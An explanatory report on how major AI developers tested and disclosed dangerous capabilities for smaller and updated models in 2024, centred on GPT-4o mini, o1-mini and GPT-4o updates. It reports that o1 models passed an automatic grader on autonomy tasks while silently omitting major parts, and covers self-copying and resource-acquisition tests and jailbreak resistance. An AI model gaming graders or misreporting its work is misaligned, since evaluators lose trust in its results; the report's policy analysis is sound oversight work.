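# How AI developers reported dangerous capabilities in smaller and updated models released in 2024

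## What the frameworks and public pledges required when a model was released

By the end of May 2024, three of the leading developers of large language models had each published a safety framework, a policy on when the developer tests its models for severe risks and what it does with the results. The three were OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. They had also all signed pledges to governments about testing and reporting.

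These documents came out between July 2023 and October 2024 and focused mostly on the next, more powerful model. Anthropic (2023) stated that the commitments in the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, mainly concerned "future more powerful versions of Claude". But many of the models that companies released in 2024 were small and cheap, or were new versions of models already on sale. Whether the rules applied to those releases depends on the exact wording and on the duty in question.

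### Smaller siblings, updates and snapshots

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a long and expensive stage called pre-training. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Post-training costs far less than pre-training but can make a model much more capable.

Smaller and updated models are both variants of an existing model. A smaller variant has fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so it runs faster and costs less. Developers often train it partly on the larger model's outputs, which makes it perform better than its size would suggest. An updated variant usually has the same pre-trained base as the original but new post-training, though outsiders can rarely confirm this because developers seldom publish such details.

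Companies that sell access to their models over the internet keep dated snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model, so that customers' software does not change its behaviour when a model is updated. One product name can therefore cover several models. For example, Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October.

### What the tests measure, and where results appear

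A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers need such tests to make responsible decisions about training, deployment and security. It distinguished them from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm.

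Testers use proxy tasks to assess dangerous capabilities because they cannot run the real experiment. In an example from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers cannot watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon with an AI's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Testers can also run human uplift trials, in which people attempt a difficult or dangerous task with an AI system's help. A pass mark is hard to set for both kinds of test, because someone first has to decide how much help counts as "meaningful" and which weapons are in scope.

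The template scorecard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives a feel for the range. One proposed test compares biologists with doctorates who write instructions for developing a biological agent, some using a search engine and some using a search engine plus GPT. Another measures how much better people do in a hacking contest with ChatGPT at their side. A third checks whether the model, with a lot of supporting software around it, can buy itself server space. (The percentages in the template are all placeholders.)

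Dangerous-capability evaluations differ from the more familiar refusal tests, in which a developer checks whether the finished product refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses may still have the dangerous knowledge. A user may find a way past the refusal, or someone who steals the model may train it to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question and stripped of safeguards. Anthropic made a similar promise in its 2024 policy. A launch announcement that reports only refusals does not show whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

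Developers who publish results usually do so in a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the format as a short document accompanying a trained model, with its intended uses and test results. The main concern then was uneven performance across groups, such as by age, sex or skin type. The original template has no dedicated section for safety evaluations or risk assessments, which *EvalCards* (2025) identifies as a weakness for reporting on today's general-purpose models. OpenAI calls its documents system cards, and developers sometimes add an addendum to an earlier card instead of publishing a new one. A card is therefore weak evidence that anyone tested the model for dangerous capabilities, or that the card includes the results.

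### When testing fell due

A framework can require a developer to test a model, put the results through an internal decision process, and publish something about them. These duties are separate, though people often conflate them. A company whose framework requires only the first two could test a variant thoroughly, discuss the results with its board, publish nothing, and still comply fully.

Developers must run a new round of dangerous-capability evaluations when a specified condition, called a trigger, is met. Four texts matter for the 2024 releases. Anthropic's first policy took effect in September 2023, and OpenAI's Beta framework followed that December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* appeared in May 2024, and the second version of Anthropic's policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), replaced the first on 15 October.

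| Framework | Growth in effective compute | Time | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (19 September 2023) | Every 4x, including during training | Every 3 months | None |
| OpenAI, Beta (18 December 2023) | More than 2x | No interval | Any non-trivial capability change; a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Every 6x, as an aim | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim | None |
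| Anthropic, version 2.0 (15 October 2024) | 4x or more since the last fully assessed model | 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | Discretion of the Responsible Scaling Officer |

All four tie each round of testing to growth in a model's abilities or to elapsed time, rather than to public release itself.

Anthropic's unit for growth was effective compute, which accounts for both training computation and improvements in training methods. An increase of K means that performance on the relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have if the developer had multiplied the baseline model's training computation by K. Suppose a developer trains two models for a month each on the same cluster, and the second model's improved training method achieves what the first method would have achieved in four months. Effective compute has risen fourfold, although both runs used the same amount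 of computation. In 2023 Anthropic planned to track effective compute through general measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text; by 2024 it planned to weight the data towards areas such as coding and science. It called the measurement an open research question and kept the option of replacing the metric.

Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute at the frontier grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. This figure is the product of 4.2 for more hardware and longer training, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for post-training gains, the last of which was an informal guess. At that rate, effective compute doubles in a little over two months, quadruples in just under five, and grows sixfold in about six. Google DeepMind estimated very roughly that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

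The reasoning behind a fixed interval is clearest in Anthropic's first policy. Its evaluations were meant to give warning while a model was still some way below the dangerous level, and Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x in effective compute. Because tests were due every 4x, a model that had just missed the warning level in one round could not, in principle, pass the dangerous level before the next. Tests were also due every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tool use that the compute count might miss. On a plain reading, though, the quarterly round was a check on Anthropic's models in general, and an update released between two rounds did not need its own.

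OpenAI's wording is the broadest of the four. The company promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", which would "include" a doubling of effective compute or an algorithmic breakthrough. Outside readers have tended to remember only the doubling. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, gives the rule as evaluations at least every 2x increase in effective training compute, which is narrower than what OpenAI wrote. A modest update that made a model noticeably better at programming, for example, would fall short of a doubling and still count as a non-trivial change. The commitment's weakness is that OpenAI set no test for what is trivial, so the judgement stayed with the company.

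OpenAI also had a deployment rule, the closest any of the frameworks came to covering every release. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk, both before and after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards. For biological threats, medium meant that a model gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, while high meant that it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Taken literally, the rule required a rating for every model OpenAI deployed, small or large, but OpenAI did not say whether a variant could use another model's rating.

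Google DeepMind committed to the least. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" that would flag when a model might reach a critical capability level (Google's term for a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards) before the next round of tests. But it was only "aiming to" run them at the stated intervals, it described the framework as exploratory, and it hoped to have it fully in place by early 2025. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained this timeline in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* by saying that they considered the risks beyond the reach of present-day models. Because Google was still building the system throughout 2024, it would be a stretch to call an interval missed that year a broken promise.

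### Anthropic's second policy

The October 2024 policy contains an explicit rule for models that do not need full testing. It took effect one week before Anthropic announced the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the original and upgraded models came out under different rules.

Anthropic's policies use AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards. ASL-2 applied to all of its models in 2024, and ASL-3 was the next, stricter set. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must adopt stricter safeguards. One threshold was the ability to help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testing is meant to show that a model is still far enough below such thresholds for ASL-2 to be adequate.

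Under Anthropic's new procedure, a preliminary assessment comes first. It is a cheap check on whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment, the full round of dangerous-capability testing. A model meets that standard in either of two ways:

- it does notably better on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, which Anthropic defined as 4x or more in effective compute;
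- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated, a category that takes in better prompting and supporting software.

The second test is measured in calendar time because Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for such gains. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, may also order a comprehensive assessment when a model meets neither test. Otherwise, under the policy, "no further testing is necessary".

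Anthropic compares a new model with the last fully assessed one, which need not be its immediate predecessor, so small increases add up. Four successive updates of 1.5x each would come to about 5x and cross the threshold for a full assessment, although none of them would do so alone. But a variant that appears soon after a fully tested flagship, and is only moderately better or somewhat worse, falls below the threshold, and Anthropic may release it based on the preliminary check.

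A comprehensive assessment takes much more work. Anthropic has to map the most likely routes to harm, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot elicit those skills from a version without safety training. It also informally forecasts how scores will change before the next round. Ideally, it finishes all this within about a month of the trigger. Anthropic cited the workload when it lengthened the interval from three months to six, saying the old schedule had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations rather than thorough ones. That seems a fair trade for flagship models, but it also halved how often the time trigger applied to updates.

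Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version of its framework in February 2025, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the Beta version in April.

### Who inside the company decided

OpenAI described the longest decision-making chain. A Preparedness team runs the evaluations, updates the scorecard and sends a monthly report to an internal Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The group's chair forwards cases with a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Leadership may also decide without the advisory group's input.

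Anthropic's first policy also required it to share evaluation results promptly with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The 2024 version added a formal Capability Report, which presents the findings and argues that the model is far enough below the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer rule on the report, and the board and the trust receive it before deployment. But the policy requires a report only after a comprehensive assessment. A variant that stays below the "notably more capable" standard does not need one, so the board has no such report to read and the company has none to summarise in public.

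Google DeepMind did not name an office or committee. If a model reached an evaluation threshold, the company would draw up a response plan. If safeguards were not ready, it would hold back deployment or development, or add further checks.

### What had to become public

The frameworks committed developers to publishing less than many readers assume. OpenAI promised to document its reports and decisions and share them with its board and, with redactions, within the company. It said it would "maintain" a scorecard but did not promise to publish it for any given model. Its framework mentions system cards once, in a list of the company's existing safety practices. So when OpenAI published Preparedness results in a system card, it did more than its framework required. Independent auditors were supposed to check the evaluations as often as the advisory group decided, but OpenAI did not promise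 to publish the audits either.

Anthropic's first policy contained two separate promises. The company would publish model cards for "significant new models", describing their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. It would also share evaluation results publicly after deployment "where possible", either in the first model card or later, if a delay served a broad safety interest. Both promises left room for interpretation. It was unclear whether an upgrade with the same name counted as "new", or whether a small, cheap model counted as "significant". The 2024 policy kept the phrase "significant new models", but its glossary does not define it. "Evaluations" in a model card could also mean school-exam benchmarks as easily as tests for bioweapons.

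Anthropic's 2024 framework is firmer about publication. Anthropic committed to releasing summaries of the related Capability Reports when it deploys a model, and expected to post updates on its assessments at least every six to twelve months. For a flagship model that has just gone through comprehensive assessment, this means a summary is due at deployment. A variant that falls below the threshold for that assessment has no Capability Report to summarize, so only the older promise of a model card for significant new models remains.

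Google DeepMind did not promise to publish evaluation results. It was "exploring" internal policies for alerting relevant bodies when a model met an evaluation threshold. Such policies would cover only models that met a threshold, and the relevant bodies did not clearly include the public.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Unlike the frameworks, the public pledges attach duties to release, but only for a narrower class of models.

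*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made to the US government in July 2023. In the first, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities) for all major public releases of new models within scope, with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities and a model's capacity to copy itself. In the sixth, they promised to publish reports for all "new significant model public releases within scope". These reports were to include the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them. The sixth commitment is the closest of all the promises here to a duty to publish dangerous-capability results at release.

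Which models the commitments cover depends on the words "within scope". Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. Within days, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any model no more capable than GPT-4.

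The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the time of each model's launch. Under the first reading, any later model that is stronger overall than the GPT-4 of that summer is in scope, which would include several of the 2024 updates and perhaps some small models. Under the second, a model is in scope only if it is stronger than everything on sale when it launches, and a smaller version of an existing flagship almost never is. The named examples fit the first reading better, while the phrase "industry frontier" better fits the second. A developer that preferred to publish little could defend the second reading fairly easily.

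In September 2023 eight more companies joined under a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which compares a model with the signatory's own most advanced one. That text would cover an upgrade that surpassed the company's flagship, but not smaller models in the same family. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the eight, so the revised text is useful only as a comparison.

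*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the commitments had no monitoring mechanism and that much of their wording was vague. The paper turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming that covered all the listed risks. For indicators about a particular model, the paper assessed each company's flagship, while acknowledging that other models might also be in scope. The scores are therefore decent evidence about flagship models but hardly any evidence about smaller or updated variants.

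### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, again including all three developers, agreed to a second set of pledges. Under the first pledge in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company assesses the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, "including before deploying that model or system". Unlike the frameworks, this pledge requires an assessment before each deployment, however little the model has grown and however recently the company last ran its tests. Signatories were to consider a model's capabilities, its context of use and the strength of its safeguards, but they did not have to run new dangerous-capability evaluations each time. An argument based on another model's results could arguably count as an assessment.

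The Seoul commitments have a wider scope than the White House text, though still a limited one. They define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that only matches the most advanced ones therefore counts, which would bring in most updates to a flagship model. A cheap model that is clearly less capable than its developer's larger model probably falls outside the definition, depending on how many models count as the most advanced.

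In the seventh commitment, the companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they implement the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. In those cases, they were to share more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments. A general account of a company's testing practice would seem to satisfy this commitment, even if it included no results for any named model. The signatories separately affirmed, as current best practice, that they would publicly report capabilities and limitations, but they did not mention dangerous-capability evaluations in that passage.

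The companies' most concrete obligation was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit opened.

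## GPT-4o mini: a launch post that pointed to another model's tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July 2024, about two months after GPT-4o, its flagship model at the time. OpenAI intended the smaller model for jobs where price and speed matter, such as customer-support chatbots or software that calls a language model many times. It charged 15 cents per million input tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). A million tokens is roughly 2,500 book pages. GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT the same day, including for people on the free plan.

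### Which model each claim concerns

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), contains ten sentences on safety. The table sorts their claims by the model each is about.

| Claim | Model | Support in the post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI filters hate speech, adult content, spam and similar material out of pre-training data | OpenAI's models in general | Description of the method |
| OpenAI uses human feedback in post-training to align behaviour with its policies | OpenAI's models in general | Description of the method |
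| The model has the same built-in safety mitigations as GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | None |
| OpenAI made an assessment under its Preparedness Framework | GPT-4o | A system card and scorecard, both "forthcoming" |
| More than 70 outside experts tested for risks | GPT-4o | Details promised in the same card |
| Insights from those experts improved safety | Both | None |
| A new method, the instruction hierarchy, helps the model resist manipulation | GPT-4o mini, when reached through OpenAI's developer interface | A link to the research, no figures |
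| OpenAI will monitor use and fix new risks | GPT-4o mini | A promise |

The third and fourth claims share a sentence. OpenAI wrote that the mini "has the same safety mitigations built-in as GPT‑4o, which we carefully assessed" under its Preparedness Framework. The word "which" could refer to GPT-4o or to the mitigations but not to the mini, though a hurried reader could still think OpenAI had assessed the mini under the framework. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Slimmer, Cheaper GPT-4o Mini* (2024), a trade article from launch day, reported that OpenAI had built safety measures into the mini "that align with its Preparedness Framework", but left out GPT-4o's part in the assessment.

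The instruction hierarchy is the only safety work in the post that was specific to GPT-4o mini. This training method teaches a model to rank instructions by source, so that a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and both outrank text from a web page. OpenAI expected it to help against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). Such protection makes a product harder to misuse but is not evidence about the model's dangerous capabilities.

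The launch post's test results for GPT-4o mini all measure usefulness, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and questions about images. The post gives no results for biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or autonomous action. OpenAI named only two outside testers of GPT-4o mini, the companies Ramp and Superhuman, which tried it on tasks such as reading receipts and drafting email replies.

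### What readers could check on launch day

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, it said the model did not score above medium risk in any of the framework's four categories. It did not give the rating for each category or describe the tests. No further details were public 66 days later, when OpenAI released GPT-4o mini and cited the assessment again.

Around 26 July, OpenAI added a short "Risk Scorecard", dated 8 May, to its GPT-4o page. It gave one overall rating, which was medium both before and after mitigations. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gave the separate ratings and described the tests behind them. It was published on 8 August, 87 days after the launch of GPT-4o and 21 days after the launch of GPT-4o mini.

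Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, had been complaining about the missing scorecard since May. In the framework, OpenAI described the scorecard section as the place where it would "indicate our current assessments" for each tracked category. Stein-Perlman took this as a promise to publish, and pointed out that a single overall rating did not meet it. He also cited the White House commitment to publish safety evaluations. He was most frustrated that OpenAI took public credit for following the framework without admitting that it was behind. He thought it would probably have been fine for the company to say it was running late and give a plan for catching up.

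The framework was a public document, so a promise to fill in one of its sections naturally reads as a promise to do so publicly, which supports Stein-Perlman. But OpenAI set no deadline, so it is hard to say when it broke the promise. When the card appeared, Stein-Perlman welcomed it and said it contained most of what he had wanted, though with little detail on the dangerous-capability tests.

Press reports in July also raised doubts about the tests themselves, describing OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o as rushed, with too little time to test the final version. Stein-Perlman did not think this was necessarily serious, since testing a recent version can be enough if the model is far below the danger threshold. But he argued that it mattered more for OpenAI than for Anthropic, whose policy relied on a safety buffer between rounds of testing. He later acknowledged that OpenAI's wording was ambiguous.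 OpenAI wrote in the card that it had run evaluations throughout training and a final sweep before launch. Nobody outside the company could assess any of this on 18 July, because the results were not yet public.

### The ratings for GPT-4o

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended pre-mitigation ratings for GPT-4o of low in cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and borderline medium in persuasion. Under the framework, the highest category rating sets the overall rating, so GPT-4o counted as medium.

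OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills on 172 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which players search a deliberately vulnerable system for hidden text. The model had hacking tools and ten attempts at each task. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1% of the professional ones. It also failed all 100 trials of end-to-end autonomy tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, such as using a cloud account to set up another language model. It completed some of the individual steps but lost a lot of time to simple mistakes.

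The biology test was a human uplift trial. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Some had only the internet, some had GPT-4o, and some had a research version trained to answer without refusing. OpenAI judged the risk low and published the pass rates as a chart. Stein-Perlman thought the chart showed a clear boost for people using GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not mention in the text. If he was right, the rating looks a little too low, because OpenAI had defined low risk as help comparable to that of a textbook or a search engine. However, writing better answers is still far from being able to make a working weapon.

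Articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing on political topics, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. That was just enough for a medium rating on persuasion. The model's voice mode received a low rating.

The outside testing was less relevant to the mini than the launch post suggested. By the time the card came out, more than 100 experts had taken part, working in four phases between early March and late June. In every phase they had a version of GPT-4o that took audio input, and OpenAI asked them to concentrate on the risks that speech introduced, such as imitating a real person's voice. The mini supported only text and images at launch. Some of the experts' other subjects, such as disinformation and scientific ability, are still relevant to it.

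### What the card contains about the mini

The web and PDF versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o card differ slightly, but neither contains a risk rating for GPT-4o mini or any argument that GPT-4o's ratings cover it.

GPT-4o mini's scores appear in three tables on African languages, where OpenAI used it as one of several comparison models. The tables cover grade-school science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and reading comprehension. GPT-4o mini scored lower than GPT-4o in all 15 comparisons, by between 0.9 percentage points (science questions in English) and 32.6 points (the same questions in Northern Sotho).

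The web version has one more mention of GPT-4o mini, the only one connected with a dangerous capability. METR tested GPT-4o on long tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, running it as an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to the description attached to METR's chart, GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo, but the description gives no score for GPT-4o mini. In the PDF, OpenAI named GPT-4o mini only in the language tables.

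A one-line chart description, not public before August, suggests that GPT-4o mini may have served as a baseline in a dangerous-capability test, but this is weak evidence. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list that runs to November 2025, includes a report on GPT-4o dated 7 August 2024 but none on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI does not appear to have later published a Preparedness rating for GPT-4o mini.

### Shared safeguards, different abilities

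In the launch post, OpenAI said that GPT-4o mini had the same mitigations as GPT-4o, which it had assessed. But OpenAI's framework also calls for a pre-mitigation rating, and OpenAI promised to test the "worst known case" in each category to produce it. The claim about mitigations does not help with that rating, because two models with the same mitigations can have very different abilities without them.

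It is not conclusive for the rating after mitigations either. If "the same mitigations" means the same filters and training methods, they may still work less well on a smaller model. A developer would normally check this by measuring how often the new model refuses harmful requests, but OpenAI gave no such figures for GPT-4o mini.

The difference between safeguards and abilities mattered more in practice once customers could fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals as well as improve skills. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it planned to open fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini "in the coming days". According to *Customize GPT-4o Mini with Fine-Tuning* (2024), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, access opened on 23 July for developers in usage tiers 4 and 5, with two million free training tokens a day. That was five days after the launch and 16 days before OpenAI published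 the GPT-4o system card.

OpenAI's own reason for testing fine-tuned versions was that fine-tuning may bring out abilities that a standard model does not show. It did some of this for GPT-4o: the biology trial included the version trained not to refuse, and the card mentions custom training "where relevant" in the other tests. There is no public sign that it did the same for the mini. GPT-4o itself went through the steps in a better order. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes fine-tuning for GPT-4o customization generally available* (2024) reported that launch on 20 August, 12 days after the card. For four weeks, then, the model without published tests was open to fine-tuning more widely than the one with them. (OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.)

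### How good was the inference from GPT-4o?

OpenAI could have made a better argument. GPT-4o met the framework's standard for deployment, a rating of medium or below, even before mitigations. If GPT-4o mini was weaker than GPT-4o in all four risk categories, it would also have met the standard without any safeguards. This argument requires only that GPT-4o mini was less capable, not that the two models shared mitigations. OpenAI did not state in the launch post that GPT-4o mini was less capable in any risk category.

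The premise is probably true. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, GPT-4o mini scored 82.0% and GPT-4o scored 88.7%. The language tables and the METR chart also support it. GPT-4o itself did poorly enough in hacking and autonomy that a somewhat weaker model would have been very unlikely to cause concern. It would be surprising if a full evaluation had rated GPT-4o mini above medium in any category.

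Still, a lower exam score is indirect evidence. The gap between the two models varied enormously from task to task, and none of the published scores measures knowledge of pathogens or skill at breaking into computers. Price also affects risk, so a smaller model is not necessarily safer in every respect. OpenAI explained its medium rating for persuasion partly by comparing such a model to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", useful for scams and political messaging. GPT-4o mini was less skilled than GPT-4o but much cheaper, so it might have been the better tool for a scammer sending a million messages. This would not have raised its rating to high, which OpenAI reserved for models as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a whole country.

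OpenAI could also have argued that the framework did not require separate tests for GPT-4o mini. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the framework as a guide to the safe deployment of "our most advanced AI models", which did not include GPT-4o mini. However, the framework's deployment rule refers to models without that qualification. If GPT-4o mini needed a rating, OpenAI either gave it one privately or reused GPT-4o's rating, and it never told the public which.

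The White House commitments, which the launch post also mentions, raise a similar problem of scope. They covered only models that surpassed the frontier, and GPT-4 was one of the examples given of that frontier. OpenAI advertised that the mini beat GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The results in the GPT-4o card are more mixed. In English, the mini beat GPT-4 on the science questions (93.9% to 89.7%) but did much worse on the questions about misconceptions (66.5% to 81.3%). OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the commitments didn't cover the mini. If so, the launch post's reference to them described a duty owed for GPT-4o and gave buyers of the mini no assurance about that model.

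Some direct evidence would have taken fairly little work to produce. The biology trial needed human participants, but the hacking tasks were already built, and OpenAI had an automated set of questions on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, on which GPT-4o scored 69%. OpenAI could have tested the premise that GPT-4o mini was weaker by running the tasks and questions on it and publishing its scores beside GPT-4o's. It did much more than this for a later small model, o3-mini, in January 2025. It published a separate system card, which said the Safety Advisory Group had recommended a rating of medium before mitigations. The case for testing o3-mini was stronger because it had more advanced reasoning abilities than GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI tested it even though it too was small and low-priced.

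## o1-mini and the GPT-4o updates: two other practices at OpenAI

Eight weeks after GPT-4o mini, OpenAI released another small, low-priced model, o1-mini, and this time published a full set of dangerous-capability results on launch day. Over the following months it updated GPT-4o several times but published no such results with any of the updates.

### o1-mini, tested next to its larger sibling

o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024 together with the larger o1-preview. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. o1-mini cost developers 80% less. Its pre-training concentrated on science, technology and mathematics, and its grasp of dates and trivia was about as good as GPT-4o mini's. In the launch post, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had assessed o1-mini with "the same approach to preparedness" as o1-preview.

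In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) gave both o1 models the same ratings: medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and so medium overall. It kept these ratings after mitigations, out of caution. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o, a larger model released four months earlier, low for biological threats, so o1-mini had the higher rating in that category. OpenAI gave the higher rating because both o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, though it judged that they could not make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skills.

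OpenAI ran most of the tests on a near-final o1-preview, then added a few scores for the version it released. The table gives percentages for the versions with safety training.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 20.0 | 28.7 | 26.7 | 43.0 |
| Hacking challenges, college level | not given | 0 | 0 | 0 |
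| Hacking challenges, professional level | not given | 3.9 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Finding faults in laboratory protocols | 57.4 | 67.6 | 73.1 | 81 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 33.2 | 35.8 | 28.4 | 41.4 |
| Machine-learning interview, multiple choice | 59.8 | 77.3 | 76.8 | not given |

Whether the smaller model was the better hacker depends on which o1-preview it is up against. It edged ahead of the near-final version at two of the three levels and fell well behind the released one. The lead at professional level probably comes down to one or two challenges, and OpenAI noted that most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. (The high-school challenges do not count towards the risk rating.)

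In biology, OpenAI also tested versions without safety training, because the finished models refused many of the questions. It asked 44 biology experts to compare the models' answters with those of human experts. They preferred o1-mini's answers 67% of the time on accuracy and 51% on clarity, compared with 72% and 70% for o1-preview. But o1-mini did better on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory, arguably the criterion closest to practical help, where its answers won 80% of the time and o1-preview's 74%. OpenAI used only o1-preview in a further test, in which six experts spent a week answering questions with the model's assistance, so o1-mini's rating may have rested partly on o1-preview's results.

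Neither model completed the main autonomy tasks, such as renting a graphics processor from a cloud provider. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI's staff read them and found that the models had silently left out major parts of the tasks. METR, which had access to o1-mini for twelve days, found that neither model did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on its tasks. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities, because small changes to the supporting software had raised performance a lot and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

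These results make it hard to rank models on a single scale of capability. o1-mini beat GPT-4o in most of the biology tests but was less persuasive. Human raters put its arguments at about the 70th percentile of human writers and GPT-4o's at the 78th. A developer could not have predicted this pattern from either o1-mini's size alone or its general exam scores alone.

The card also contains evidence on shared safeguards, which OpenAI had cited in its argument for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI trained o1-mini with the same safety techniques as o1-preview, and the two scored almost the same on a standard jailbreak benchmark (0.83 and 0.84). But when outside testers used automated methods to rework requests that the models had refused, o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

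### Updates to GPT-4o

On 6 August 2024, two days before it published the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI released a new dated snapshot of GPT-4o trained to return data in exact formats that other software can read. The safety passage in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) covers only the model's continued ability to refuse unsafe requests and a new way for developers' software to detect those refusals.

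OpenAI updated the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o on a separate schedule. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates on 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024. In the August note, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version, that it was "not a new frontier-class model", and that the company did not yet know how to describe the differences in detail. The September note mentions better handling of uploaded files and memory, and the November note mentions more natural writing. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o mini on 5 November, announcing it in one sentence that did not say what had changed. None of these notes contains a dangerous-capability result.

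Developers could reach the ChatGPT version under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI described, according to Digital Trends, as a "dynamic model continuously updated" to match ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning. This also makes outside testing harder, since the version tested may since have been replaced. OpenAI still works this way. Its *Changelog* records a new version behind the name chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and promises regular updates.

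OpenAI's framework called for new tests after "any non-trivial capability change". The 2024 notes describe no change that clearly qualifies, but the update of 29 January 2025 is hard to call trivial. OpenAI called the result "a smarter model across the board", with more recent training data and higher scores in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing the results, which the framework allowed.

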